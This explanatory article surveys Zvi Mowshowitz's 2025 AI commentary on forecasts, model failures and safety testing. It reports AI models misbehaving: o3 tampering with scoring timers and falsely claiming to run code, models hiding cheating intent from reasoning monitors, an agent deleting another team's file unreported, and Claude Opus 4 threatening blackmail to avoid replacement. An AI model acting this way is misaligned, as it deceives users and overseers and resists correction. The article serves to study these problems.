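# Zvi Mowshowitz's AI coverage, April to June 2025

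## The newsletter and the dispute over how fast AI would advance

Zvi Mowshowitz is an American writer who covers artificial intelligence every week in his newsletter, Don't Worry About the Vase. He was previously a professional *Magic: The Gathering* player and a trader, and he first drew a large readership with weekly posts on Covid. Many people who work on AI safety read him, and he shares the field's central fear that AI systems more capable than humans would by default end human control over the future.

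His numbered weekly posts sort the news under recurring headings. *AI #111*, from April 2025, has sections on jobs, copyright and regulation, and *AI #117*, from May, collects examples of "mundane utility", his term for AI's everyday usefulness. Longer posts cover a single subject. In both kinds of post, he quotes other people at length and puts his verdict under each passage, so readers usually see an opponent's own words first, though he chooses which ones.

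Some terms recur throughout. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its makers and users intend. Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model by rewarding outputs that score well on some measure. Reward hacking is scoring well on the measure while defeating its purpose, for instance by rigging a test to pass. A system card is the report a developer publishes with a model, covering its abilities, risks and safety tests.

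The main events of the quarter, all in 2025:

- April 3: the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, publishes the scenario *AI 2027*.
- April 5: Meta releases Llama 4.
- April 15: Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor publish "AI as Normal Technology".
- April 16: OpenAI releases o3, a strong reasoning model that often invents facts.
- April 25: OpenAI updates GPT-4o, which flatters users so heavily that the company withdraws the update within days.
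- May 5: OpenAI says its nonprofit will keep control of the company.
- May 22: Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4. The same day the House passes a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws.
- Early June: Apple researchers publish "The Illusion of Thinking".
- June 10: Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, publishes "The Gentle Singularity".

### AI 2027

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland wrote the scenario *AI 2027* with the blogger Scott Alexander and two colleagues. Kokotajlo had left OpenAI in 2024 and, according to the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement, which put millions of dollars of equity at risk. Lifland ranks first on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's all-time leaderboard. About a million people visited the scenario's page in its first few weeks.

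The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company. Through 2025 and 2026 its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves, improve steadily but still make mistakes and cannot work alone for long. In early 2027 they become "superhuman coders", able to do an AI researcher's programming far faster and more cheaply than a person. Kokotajlo guessed that superhuman coders would make progress in algorithms about five times faster, but AI progress as a whole only about two and a half times faster, because the supply of computing power would grow no faster than before. A superhuman AI researcher would make algorithmic progress about 25 times faster. Each generation of AI helps build the next, causing a rapid acceleration known as an intelligence explosion.

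During 2027, OpenBrain's staff find suggestive evidence that their best system is misaligned, while a Chinese rival is close behind. The scenario then has two endings. In one, the company rolls back to an earlier model and rebuilds with systems whose written reasoning faithfully reflects what they are doing. This works, though it delays the company by a few months. In the other, the company applies a shallow patch that makes the warning signs disappear, the AI keeps pretending to be aligned, and everyone dies.

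AI 2027 presented this scenario as a baseline in which existing trends continue. Its title overstated the authors' confidence in the date. Their median estimates, given in a footnote on the front page, were somewhat later than 2027, and Alexander gave only about a 20% chance that events would move as fast as in the story.

In his first post on *AI 2027*, Mowshowitz discloses that he reviewed the website before publication, took part in a wargame based on the scenario, and had ranked the project as his top charity when he advised a grantmaking fund. The post covers a long interview that Kokotajlo and Alexander gave to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, and most of it concerns whether automated researchers would speed up research.

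Patel doubted it. He argued that AI companies keep their core teams to 20 or 30 people for a reason, and that computing power is the scarce input. One Napoleon may be worth 40,000 soldiers, he said, but that doesn't make ten of them worth 400,000. Kokotajlo replied that his model already assumes steeply diminishing returns from extra minds, and that the gains come from faster thinking and better judgement about which experiments to run. Mowshowitz found this convincing and called broad scepticism "a rather bizarre position to take". He thought Kokotajlo and his co-authors conceded too much in several places. Patel expected that AIs would need a long period of trial and error to learn to run a huge organisation. Mowshowitz answered that copies of one system, sharing goals and trusting each other, would avoid most of the problems people have in coordinating, and could at worst copy human institutions.

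His answer is stronger on organisation than on computing power. Fast, clever agents surely get more done, but if each experiment uses the same chips for the same number of hours, the gain depends on how much better the experiments are. Kokotajlo's figures, five times for algorithms and two and a half times overall, already allow for part of Patel's objection.

Mowshowitz doubted the happy ending most. He noted that the scenario needs some fortunate assumptions for one pause and rollback to be enough. Kokotajlo put the chance of catastrophe at about 70%. Alexander put it at about 20%, partly because he thought alignment might happen by default, an idea Mowshowitz called "hopium". The wargame had also left Mowshowitz worried that people would gradually hand over control even if nobody seized it, because the players in his group all ended up doing what the superintelligent AIs advised.

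Max Harms of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had smaller objections. In MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, he agreed with the broad picture and placed the loss of human control mostly in 2028, but found the scenario unrealistically smooth.

### Electricity and self-fulfilling prophecy

Mowshowitz's second post, a day later, collected reactions from elsewhere, and readers argued about power supply in the comments. The scenario's supplement assumes that AI companies buy up existing and planned generating capacity. One reader replied that most planned grid expansion already has a customer and that new capacity needs permits, turbines and transformers. Going off the grid would save some time, the reader added, but nowhere near enough to add more than 100 gigawatts by 2027. Others thought an industry with so much capital could easily outbid everyone else. The first reader answered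 that high prices would not get transformers built.

In the podcast post, Mowshowitz's own reply to such bottlenecks was about incentives. The scenario assumes an arms race in which governments grant special economic zones free of normal regulation. He added that even without a race, the economic value of letting AI proceed is so large that somebody will clear the way unless there is coordination to stop it. This is a good answer on permits, but a much weaker one on equipment with long manufacturing queues, where the sceptical reader has the stronger case, at least about the scenario's dates.

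Another objection was that a vivid forecast helps to bring about what it describes. Saffron Huang, interviewed in Reboot's *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*, called trying to predict AI outcomes accurately "highly counterproductive for good outcomes". In Huang's view, the display of forecasting credentials in *AI 2027* creates an illusion of certainty, especially for people who have thought little about AI. *AI 2027* anticipates the objection in its fourth footnote, which a commenter quotes in *SE Gyges' response to AI-2027*. The footnote denies any attempt at a self-fulfilling prophecy and expresses the hope that the events will not happen.

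Mowshowitz defended publishing by arguing that people have to make decisions about the future anyway, and make them better when forecasters share their probabilities and reasons. He also valued the scenario's detail because it lets readers find the exact step they reject. This only partly answers Huang, who was concerned about how an audience behaves after reading a story about an unavoidable race. A well-reasoned probability can influence that behaviour as easily as a bad one.

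### The attack on the timeline models

The most careful criticism came in June from a physicist who writes as titotal. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* examines the calculations behind the predicted date of the superhuman coder. The calculations start from the time horizon, a measure devised by the evaluation group METR. An 80% time horizon of one hour means that an AI succeeds on 80% of the tasks that take a skilled human an hour. METR had found that time horizons were growing roughly exponentially.

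The forecasters gave substantial weight to a faster, "superexponential" curve, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The assumption matters enormously. If the first doubling takes time *T*, then *n* doublings take

*T* + 0.9*T* + 0.81*T* + … = 10*T*(1 − 0.9ⁿ).

Twenty doublings, roughly a millionfold increase, take 20*T* on an exponential trend and about 8.8*T* on this one. The total stays below 10*T* for any number of doublings, so the curve reaches an infinite time horizon on a fixed date.

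Titotal objected that the forecasters had picked the 10% figure with little justification and attached no uncertainty to it. Titotal also argued that the METR data had only 11 points, and that curves implying very different futures fit them about equally well. Another complaint concerned the separate speed-up the model applied for AI's help with research. Run backwards, it implied that algorithmic progress was 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, but one of the forecasters put the true figure between 3% and 30%. Titotal also found that a more elaborate version of the model appeared to use a curve fitted to RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning engineering tasks, but that the forecasters had typed the date into the code by hand.

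In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, Mowshowitz accepted much of the critique. He agreed that nearly every parameter needed more uncertainty, that the 66% mismatch was a real error and that the model needed reworking there. He suspected that the elaborate version was mostly guesswork and said he would prefer something simpler. But he defended the underlying idea, arguing that a worker who can reliably sustain a project for a year has already solved most of what makes a ten-year project hard. Since AIs do not age, he saw no reason for the difficulty to keep rising. He also thought it fair for forecasters to adjust a fitted curve by judgement, provided they say so, and Lifland admitted that the website should have made this clear.

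Titotal and Mowshowitz disagreed more deeply about what a model is for. Titotal wanted strong theory or a good match with past data before anyone based life decisions on a forecast, and had seen people base such decisions on this one. Mowshowitz replied that people can't put off these decisions until models meet the standards of physics, and that the alternative to a rough model is usually a number somebody made up. The economist Tyler Cowen took the episode as proof that AI forecasts need traditional peer review. Mowshowitz answered, "This is the peer! This is the review!" A reader commented that most of the audience had encountered *AI 2027* before any such review took place. That seems right, and videos based on it had reached millions of people.

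Another reader pointed out a weakness in Mowshowitz's argument that uncertainty also meant progress might be faster than the model predicts. The central date was only two years away, which left little room for "much faster" but unlimited room for "much slower". Realistic error bars would therefore have made the average date later. Mowshowitz's own estimate was also later than the model's, since he found 2027 "totally plausible" for a superhuman coder but had a "substantially longer" median.

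### The case for slow change

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, rejected the premise that intelligence is the thing to track. They call AI a normal technology as a description of present AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a recommendation about how to treat it. "Normal" means that AI remains a tool and that people and institutions determine how fast it changes the world. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the term includes technologies with large effects.

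The prediction depends on distinguishing invention, innovation and diffusion, which talk of "AI progress" treats as one thing. In an example from a legal scholar's review in Jotwell, building a better language model is invention, turning it into a useful legal research tool is innovation, and getting law firms to adopt the tool throughout their work is diffusion. Most of what generative AI had produced so far was invention. In slides from *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan stresses the gap between models and products, and warns that tests of a model do not show whether a product built on it is useful. According to 4o4 AI's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor later argued that society has many points at which to intervene, because benefits and harms arise when people deploy a system.

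Mowshowitz partly agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that AI spreads slowly. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, he asks why existing models had produced so few scams, so little cybercrime and no giant boost in productivity, and answers that "People Don't Do Things" and do not know what is possible. But he disagrees with them that AI is a tool. He argues that earlier technologies left humans as the most capable agents around, so people always had new work to move into. If AI does everything better, it does the new work too, and firms or countries that hand decisions to it outcompete those that wait.

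Apple's researchers challenged the forecast by questioning whether the models could reason at all. *AI 2027* depends on systems that can string together very long chains of correct steps. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) tested "large reasoning models", which write out a train of thought before answering, against ordinary language models with the same computing budget. The tests were puzzles whose difficulty the researchers could raise gradually. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. Ordinary models did better on easy versions, reasoning models did better on moderately difficult ones, and both failed completely on hard ones. Leading models solved puzzles with seven discs less than 80% of the time and almost never solved those with eight. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, argued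 in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, that the result showed even the newest systems fail to reason reliably beyond the kinds of problem they trained on.

Critics of the study objected to the length of the answers it required. Solving *n* discs takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so fifteen discs need at least 32,767, and the researchers asked for every move. Even at five tokens a move (a token is a word or part of one), that comes to more than 160,000 tokens, more than models of the time could write in one reply. A mock paper making this point circulated so widely that the Austin ML Journal Club (2025) discussed it as genuine research and later posted a correction. The arithmetic is still correct. In his June post *Give Me a Reason(ing Model)*, Mowshowitz made much the same complaint, that the researchers had demanded a list of individual moves instead of a method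 and then treated failure to complete the list as inability to reason.

The complaint does not explain the failures at eight discs, where the puzzle takes only 255 moves. *Not All AI Skeptics Think Alike* (Dubach, 2025) adds that the models cut their reasoning short as they neared the point of collapse, even with budget left, and did no better when the researchers gave them the solution procedure. Accumulated errors could explain part of this, since a model that gets each move right 99% of the time completes 255 in a row only about 8% of the time. Mowshowitz discussed such errors in his reply to titotal, and expected designers to build systems that detect mistakes and recover. The software engineer Goedecke doubted that the puzzles were a fair sample, since developers had trained these models on mathematics and code. Apple's study found a real weakness in models working unaided, but results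 from one date are little evidence of how long it will last.

### Fast but gentle

Altman took a third position in "The Gentle Singularity". He wrote that "the takeoff has started" and described current AI tools as an early form of self-improvement. He expected systems that could produce novel insights in 2026 and robots doing real-world tasks perhaps in 2027. Mowshowitz observed that this timetable amounts to "AI 2028", so he had little disagreement with Altman about speed.

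Mowshowitz disputed Altman's claim that the singularity would be gentle. Altman expected people to adapt, as they did after the industrial revolution, and to merge gradually with their machines. Mowshowitz answered that nobody adapts to a decapitation, and offered chess as a better precedent. For a brief period a human and a computer together could beat a computer alone, but then the human stopped adding anything. He was harshest about Altman's plan to solve alignment and then make superintelligence cheap and widely available. He objected that the plan gives no method for solving alignment and that its two goals conflict, because AIs that follow what humanity "collectively" wants can't also give each user wide freedom. Altman left such questions for society to start discussing soon, but Mowshowitz replied that a singularity stays gentle only if somebody answers them beforehand.

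### The position in late 2026

These writers could all agree that hospitals and law firms change slowly, but they disagree about whether AI research can speed itself up before that matters. An AI company adopts its own tools the same week it invents them, and it needs no regulator's permission to use them on its own code. If AI speeds up its own development there, slow adoption elsewhere protects nobody. The best counter-argument came from someone who had commented on a draft of *AI 2027* and repeated the point under Mowshowitz's second post. The commenter argued that in mid-2027 people would still be better than AI at research tasks that last weeks, because these tasks give feedback slowly and use a lot of computing power.

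Kokotajlo and Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, were the first to move their dates. By June 2025 Kokotajlo had shifted his central estimate from 2027 to 2028, and Lifland's revised model gave dates generally a year or two later than the original, partly because recent model releases had disappointed. The year in the title of their 2026 follow-up, *AI 2040: Plan A*, is not a new forecast. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that the follow-up is a proposal for what governments should do.

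AI capability has since risen very fast. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. When *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al.) introduced the benchmark in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. The projects are long, messy commercial jobs, and the result is hard to reconcile with reading the collapse Apple reported as a fixed limit.

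AI's progress has hardly shown up in economic data. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher than a year before, at the low end of its range over the past two years. Narayanan and Kapoor would predict this combination of soaring test scores and ordinary growth. Mowshowitz also has an explanation, which he got from OpenAI's o3-pro. Altman had written that scientists were already two or three times more productive, and the economist Robin Hanson asked why their wages had not risen to match. Mowshowitz put the question to o3-pro, which answered that pay and measured output lag a technical shock by years. If so, the 2.1% figure is weak evidence against a fast takeoff, but accepting this explanation also means conceding that diffusion takes years.

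Neither figure measures the loop. Freelance projects come with a brief and a client, unlike open-ended research, and national productivity would stay flat through much of *AI 2027* even if the scenario came true, because the early acceleration happens inside one company. The more telling number is how much faster algorithms improve with AI's help, which is the number titotal found to be wrong in the model. The steep part of the scenario's curve falls in 2027. According to AI Futures Project's page on reactions and bets, the *AI 2027* team will pay the researcher Jan Kulveit $100 if the scenario proves less accurate by April 2028 than Kokotajlo's earlier forecast, *What 2026 Looks Like*, and collect $800 if it does not. Mowshowitz is on the list of possible judges.

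## Models that invented facts and flattered users: o3, GPT-4o, Llama 4 and Grok

*AI 2027* describes a model that lies to hide its failures and get better ratings. Within weeks of the scenario's publication, Mowshowitz quoted that passage in a post about o3, which OpenAI had just released alongside a smaller model, o4-mini. Both are reasoning models that can search the web, run code and analyse images as they work.

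In his review, *o3 Will Use Its Tools For You*, Mowshowitz said he expected to use o3 for most of his queries because it does what a user asks without elaborate prompting. He also warned that it invented facts remarkably often. He opened a follow-up, *o3 Is a Lying Liar*, with "I love o3", then said he had underestimated the problem. When one user asked where to get oatmeal, o3 claimed to have made several phone calls in eight seconds to check. Another user found that o3 had added a false statement about the user's own actions to a draft email.

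OpenAI had measured the problem before release. Its system card for the two models gives results on PersonQA, a set of questions about people whose answers are public, with the older o1 for comparison:

| Model | Correct answers | Hallucinated answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| o1 | 47% | 16% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% |

OpenAI expected a small model like o4-mini to have less knowledge and invent more. It said o3 gets more right and more wrong because it makes more claims overall. Mowshowitz replied that it shouldn't be making more claims. If both columns are shares of all the questions, o3 answered 92% of them and o1 answered 63%. The extra 29 points consisted of 12 points of correct answers and 17 of invented ones, so answering more questions did more harm than good. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) still doubted that one internal test deserved so many headlines. On SimpleQA,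 a broader set of factual questions, the gap was much smaller (51% for o3 against 44% for o1).

Transluce, an outside research group, found stranger behaviour when it tested a pre-release version of o3 that had no tool for running code. In a thread that Mowshowitz quoted in his review, the group reported that o3 claimed to have run code on its own laptop in 71 of more than a thousand conversations. When a user asked for a random prime number, o3 gave a number divisible by 3 and claimed to have checked it with software. It then blamed a typing error and said that a clipboard glitch had lost the real prime. Transluce suggested that rewarding correct final answers encourages blind guessing, and that pretending to use a code tool may have improved accuracy on some training tasks.

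METR, the evaluation group behind the time-horizon measure, caught o3 cheating in 1% to 2% of its attempts. When asked to make a graphics-chip program run faster, o3 instead tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs, for example by altering the timer to record almost no time. It also cheated in 7 of 164 attempts on a set of research tasks. If METR had counted those as successes, o3's total would have been well above expert level.

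PersonQA doesn't distinguish lies from bad guesses, and some of Transluce's evidence suggests o3 wasn't being deliberately deceitful. In some cases, a summary of o3's reasoning included a plan to tell the truth, but o3 then made up an answer. The METR cases are harder to excuse. In one, o3 described its own method in a code comment as a "cheating route".

Mowshowitz at first thought he was an exception, writing that o3 did not seem to lie to him. He gave some of the credit to his custom instructions and to the amount of his own writing in o3's training data. He left that claim in the post but added that right after he hit send, o3 had lied to him "rather brazenly" about summer camps, and that until then he might just have been asking the right questions.

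### Does punishing a cheat teach it to hide?

Mowshowitz blamed reinforcement learning. He wrote that earlier chatbots, trained mainly on people's ratings of their answers, had ended up roughly aligned "to the vibes", but that agents trained hard to complete tasks would often use their new abilities to cheat when they got the chance.

Mowshowitz thought that penalising cheating during training would make matters worse in the long run. Hacks that the grader misses still earn the full reward, so training favours hacks that are hard to spot and models that cheat only when nobody is likely to notice. He added a point he got from o3 itself, that a model penalised for cheating in training learns not to cheat there but may still cheat in real use. As models improve, the developer believes the problem has gone away and is "sitting on a time bomb".

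Mowshowitz called the worst version "The Most Forbidden Technique". A developer reads the model's written reasoning, finds a sentence such as "I'm going to lie to the user", and punishes the model until it stops writing such things down. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (Baker et al., 2025), OpenAI researchers had already reported a similar result. They penalised a model when a monitor found signs of cheating in its reasoning, and after enough of this training it kept cheating but hid its intent. Mowshowitz credited the major labs with avoiding the technique, and took the openness of o3's lies as a sign that they had.

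Mowshowitz concluded that reward hacking can be mitigated but not really solved. Developers can close loopholes, add second checks and hire people to attack the system, but he expected these measures to let some reward hacking through once models were much smarter than their supervisors.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made the hopeful case by asking whether developers could train agents in many different environments, so that a trick that works in one is useless in the next and only general skill is rewarded. Mowshowitz answered that finding exploits is itself a general skill. Patel also asked whether commercial need would force a fix, since an agent that cheats is no use to a customer. He thought it would be odd if companies made agents reliable in every situation except those that involve taking over the world. Mowshowitz agreed about the incentive, and thought everyone was underinvesting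 in alignment even from a purely commercial point of view. But customers pay for agents that don't visibly cheat, and a model that hides its cheating well can also meet that demand.

Mowshowitz's argument assumes that a model will find hidden cheats more easily than honest solutions. Training pushes a model towards whatever earns reward most easily, so penalties for cheating lead to concealment if that assumption holds and to honesty if it doesn't. He expected hidden cheats to become easier to find as models grew more capable. But honest solutions become easier to find too, and he gave no reason to think that greater capability would help cheating more. His case is strongest for tasks at the limit of a model's ability, where it may be unable to find an honest solution.

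### The GPT-4o update

On April 25, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the standard model in ChatGPT. Users soon found that the model praised almost anything they proposed. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day.

Willison called OpenAI's short first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, "relatively thin". OpenAI published a much fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on May 2. It explained that OpenAI scores a model's answers on a mixture of reward signals and trains the model to produce more of the high-scoring ones. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward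 signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

An invented example shows how little it takes. Suppose the total score is the main reward plus the thumbs rating multiplied by a weight *w*. An honest answer scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.4 on thumbs. A flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. The totals are

honest: 0.8 + 0.4*w*

flattering: 0.5 + 0.9*w*

and the flattering answer wins once *w* is above 0.6. At a weight of 0.5 the honest answer leads by 1.00 to 0.95. At 0.7 it trails by 1.08 to 1.13, and training now pushes the model towards flattery, although nobody chose to reward it.

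OpenAI's checks before launch did not stop the update. Its automated tests looked good, and so did an A/B test, in which a small group of users tried the new version and OpenAI compared their reactions with those of other users. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, even though its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, discourages it. OpenAI launched the update because the users liked it, and later called this "the wrong call". Willison thought the biggest mistake was trusting the metrics over the testers. The A/B test was also a poor safeguard because it relied partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had trained the model to get good ratings.

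Mowshowitz was glad that OpenAI had published so much, but what it described appalled him. He wanted the expert testers to be able to block a launch until someone persuaded them to allow it. He also asked for a test of every rule in the Model Spec, because OpenAI seemed to look only for failures it had already thought of. He wanted OpenAI to stop using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward and use them only for assessment.

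OpenAI partly met the first demand. It promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the A/B results were good and the only evidence was testers' impressions. It also promised a sycophancy test, better tests against the Model Spec, and an early trial phase for volunteers. It did not promise to drop thumbs ratings from training, and it had a reason to keep them, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Moving the ratings from training to assessment would in any case have solved only half the problem, because OpenAI had gone ahead with the April launch on the basis of its assessment results.

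John Pressman, an AI researcher who writes often about how training shapes models, objected that outsiders lacked the facts to judge. OpenAI and Anthropic might be taking every reasonable precaution and failing anyway, which would be bad news, or they might be careless, which they could fix. Mowshowitz answered that the account was detailed enough to condemn the decision to launch. He's right, since OpenAI condemned it too. Pressman's argument is stronger on how the flattery got into the model, because OpenAI gave no weights and no comparison of the model with and without the thumbs data, and called its explanation an "early assessment".

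The rollback did not end sycophancy. Futurism's *Sycophancy R Us* found little sign of a fix two weeks later. A year on, Anthropic examined how people ask its model Claude for personal guidance. In a passage that Willison quotes, it reported sycophantic behaviour in 38% of conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships, two subjects it described as exceptions.

### Llama 4 and Grok

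Meta had faced the same pressure to please people three weeks before OpenAI did. LMArena is a website where visitors see two anonymous answers to their question and vote for the better one. When Meta released Llama 4 on April 5, it advertised an LMArena score of 1417 for the mid-sized model, Maverick, which put it in second place. The score came from a version tuned for chat, but people could only download a different version, which later ranked 32nd.

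When LMArena published Meta's winning answers, Mowshowitz read them and thought they were awful, long-winded and ingratiating. He concluded that Meta had optimised for LMArena or something very similar, and stopped trusting the company's claims about its models. Meta's announcement had said that the score belonged to an experimental chat version, and the company said that it tries out many such variants. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who ran Meta's generative AI work, denied a separate rumour that the company had trained on test answers, and blamed uneven quality on services that were still setting the model up. Mowshowitz also thought the rumour was probably false. He noted that a company has to work to keep test questions out of more than 22 trillion tokens of training text, so carelessness alone could explain suspicious scores.

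LMArena voters and ChatGPT users who click thumbs up or down judge an answer in a few seconds, often on a subject they know little about. They reward answers that make a good impression and penalize errors only when they notice them.

Grok went wrong for a different reason. On May 14 the chatbot, built by Elon Musk's xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions on the social network X. xAI said that an unauthorised change to the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, had directed Grok to give a particular answer on a political subject. The company promised to publish its prompts and to stop staff from changing them without review.

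Grok's behavior came from an instruction rather than a reward signal, so removing the instruction was enough to stop it. xAI had failed to control its employees for the second time that year. In February it had blamed one employee for an instruction that told Grok to ignore sources accusing Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Publishing the prompts is a good remedy for this kind of failure because any outsider can check them. It would have done little about GPT-4o's flattery, which came from training.

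### Looking inside the models

In "The Urgency of Interpretability", published in April 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that people should not deploy very powerful AI while they remain ignorant of how it works. Interpretability is the study of a model's internal computations, and Amodei hoped for something like a brain scan that would reveal whether training had left a model with a tendency to lie or seek power. He described an exercise in which one Anthropic team planted a flaw in a model and asked others to find it. Several succeeded, some of them with interpretability tools. He wanted such tools to detect most problems reliably by 2027.

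Mowshowitz argued that month that developers could occasionally use such tools to check a model but should keep them out of training, for the same reason that they should not punish its written reasoning. A model trained to pass the scan may learn to fool it. Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, had said he would be calmer once models stopped deceiving users and interpretability research showed that the fix had not just hidden the deception. Mowshowitz agreed that this "would help a lot", though he did not think an honest model would necessarily be safe. Amodei's scan would therefore address part of his worry, provided that nobody trains against it.

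### Whether the problem grew

Mowshowitz predicted that lying and cheating would get worse as models became more capable and companies did more reinforcement learning. He thought a company could still build a particular model without the problem, but that doing so would get steadily harder.

By mid-2026, the evidence seemed to support Mowshowitz. The UK AI Security Institute gave five leading models hacking exercises with clear rules, and all five tried to cheat, in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Forkast reported that METR had caught OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any public model it had evaluated before. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on a hacking benchmark with instructions not to cheat. The strictest instructions cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to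 8.5%, but four models cheated more, and the cheating shifted from searching the web for answers towards probing the test's own infrastructure. Mowshowitz had predicted this kind of shift, but the study changed only the models' instructions, so it provides little evidence about the effects of penalties in training.

In December the security startup Gray Swan published much better results. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* includes a test of 20 models as agents in 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a large file that another team was using and did not report the deletion. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in only 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. InternetUA's report (2026) gives 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's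 smaller Gemini 3.8 Flash.

These rates count against the simple form of the forecast. Some of the most capable models available cheat least, and two models from one company differ by more than fifty points, so a developer's choices clearly matter a great deal. Patel's guess about commercial pressure seems right here. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, in *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, goes further and finds much less reward hacking than he would have expected from reinforcement learning. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* disputes the optimistic reading. It argues that models oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they have not, mostly on large tasks that a program can't easily check, so a benchmark with automatic scoring would detect little of this behavior.

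Mowshowitz's argument about hiding is harder to test this way, because it also predicts a fall in detected cheating. One approach is to ask the model. *How confessions can keep language models honest* (OpenAI, 2025) describes training models to report their own shortcuts by rewarding honest admissions, so that the model isn't punished for owning up. But when the UK AI Security Institute asked models about their attempted cheating, the models did not consistently acknowledge it, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. The institute allowed that some models may have misunderstood what was permitted, so their answers are only weak evidence of hiding.

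## Claude 4: the safety report, the backlash and the rival releases

On May 22, 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, with a system card of more than 120 pages. Anthropic had looked for bad behaviour, found a good deal of it and published the details, and many people were furious. OpenAI, by contrast, had launched its flattering version of GPT-4o without testing for flattery.

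### Why Anthropic applied ASL-3

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) sets numbered levels of safeguards, with stronger ones for models with more dangerous abilities. Opus 4 was the first model to launch under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Its two parts are filters that check requests and answers for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and security that protects the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft.

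A model needs ASL-3 if it could significantly help somebody with a basic technical education make and use such weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) reports that the company could not rule this out for Opus 4, though it had for every earlier model. The card does not conclude that Opus 4 could give such help.

In one of the main tests, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only the internet, and the others also had a Claude model without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

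| Group | Average score | Uplift over control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Internet only | 25% ± 13 | – |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11 | 1.70 times |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13 | 2.53 times |

Anthropic had decided that an uplift of up to 2.8 times was acceptable and that 5 times would add significant risk. Opus 4 was under the lower limit, but not safely, because an uplift of 2.8 means a score of 70%, which is well within the margin of error around Opus 4's 63%. However, every participant made mistakes that would have made the plan fail.

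Mowshowitz pointed out in *Claude 4 You* that the upper mark was impossible to reach, because the control group scored 25% and five times that is 125%. Anthropic's alternative mark, a raw gain of 0.8, looks just as unreachable, since it would take a score of 105%. With a control group scoring this high, the trial could clear a model but not show that one was dangerous. Other evidence was mixed. Deloitte's specialists saw substantially more risk in some steps of the process, but Opus 4 beat experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, one fewer than its predecessor.

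Mowshowitz praised Anthropic for deciding to apply ASL-3 to Opus 4 without waiting for proof that it was needed. The company could have used the result of 2.53, which was below the 2.8 threshold, as an excuse not to. He argued that any sane risk manager who doesn't know whether there is danger assumes that there is. He expected Anthropic to find eventually that Opus 4 did not need ASL-3 yet, and said that stepping down would be no embarrassment, because a company that applies enough security will sometimes apply more than it needs.

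Mowshowitz's two main criticisms were about theft of the model's weights. Nine days before the launch, Anthropic had loosened the ASL-3 security rule so that its defences no longer had to stop theft by an employee with access to systems that process the weights. Anthropic called the change minor. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research was not so sure, and Mowshowitz agreed with him, because the exemption could cover a lot of people. He disliked the timing even more, since it looked as if Anthropic had been about to miss its own standard. He also objected that the weights were not safe from China or any other attacker with similar resources, though he gave Anthropic credit for admitting this and thought Google and OpenAI were no better protected. These gaps are serious because a thief would get the model without its misuse filters. Outside testers soon got past those filters, which Anthropic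 had designed to make misuse slower and easier to detect and did not expect to stop everyone.

### What the alignment tests found

The best-known test made Opus 4 an assistant at a fictional company. Emails revealed that a new system would soon replace it and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. The system prompt told it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair in 84% of runs even when the emails described the new system as more capable and sharing its values, and more often when the values differed.

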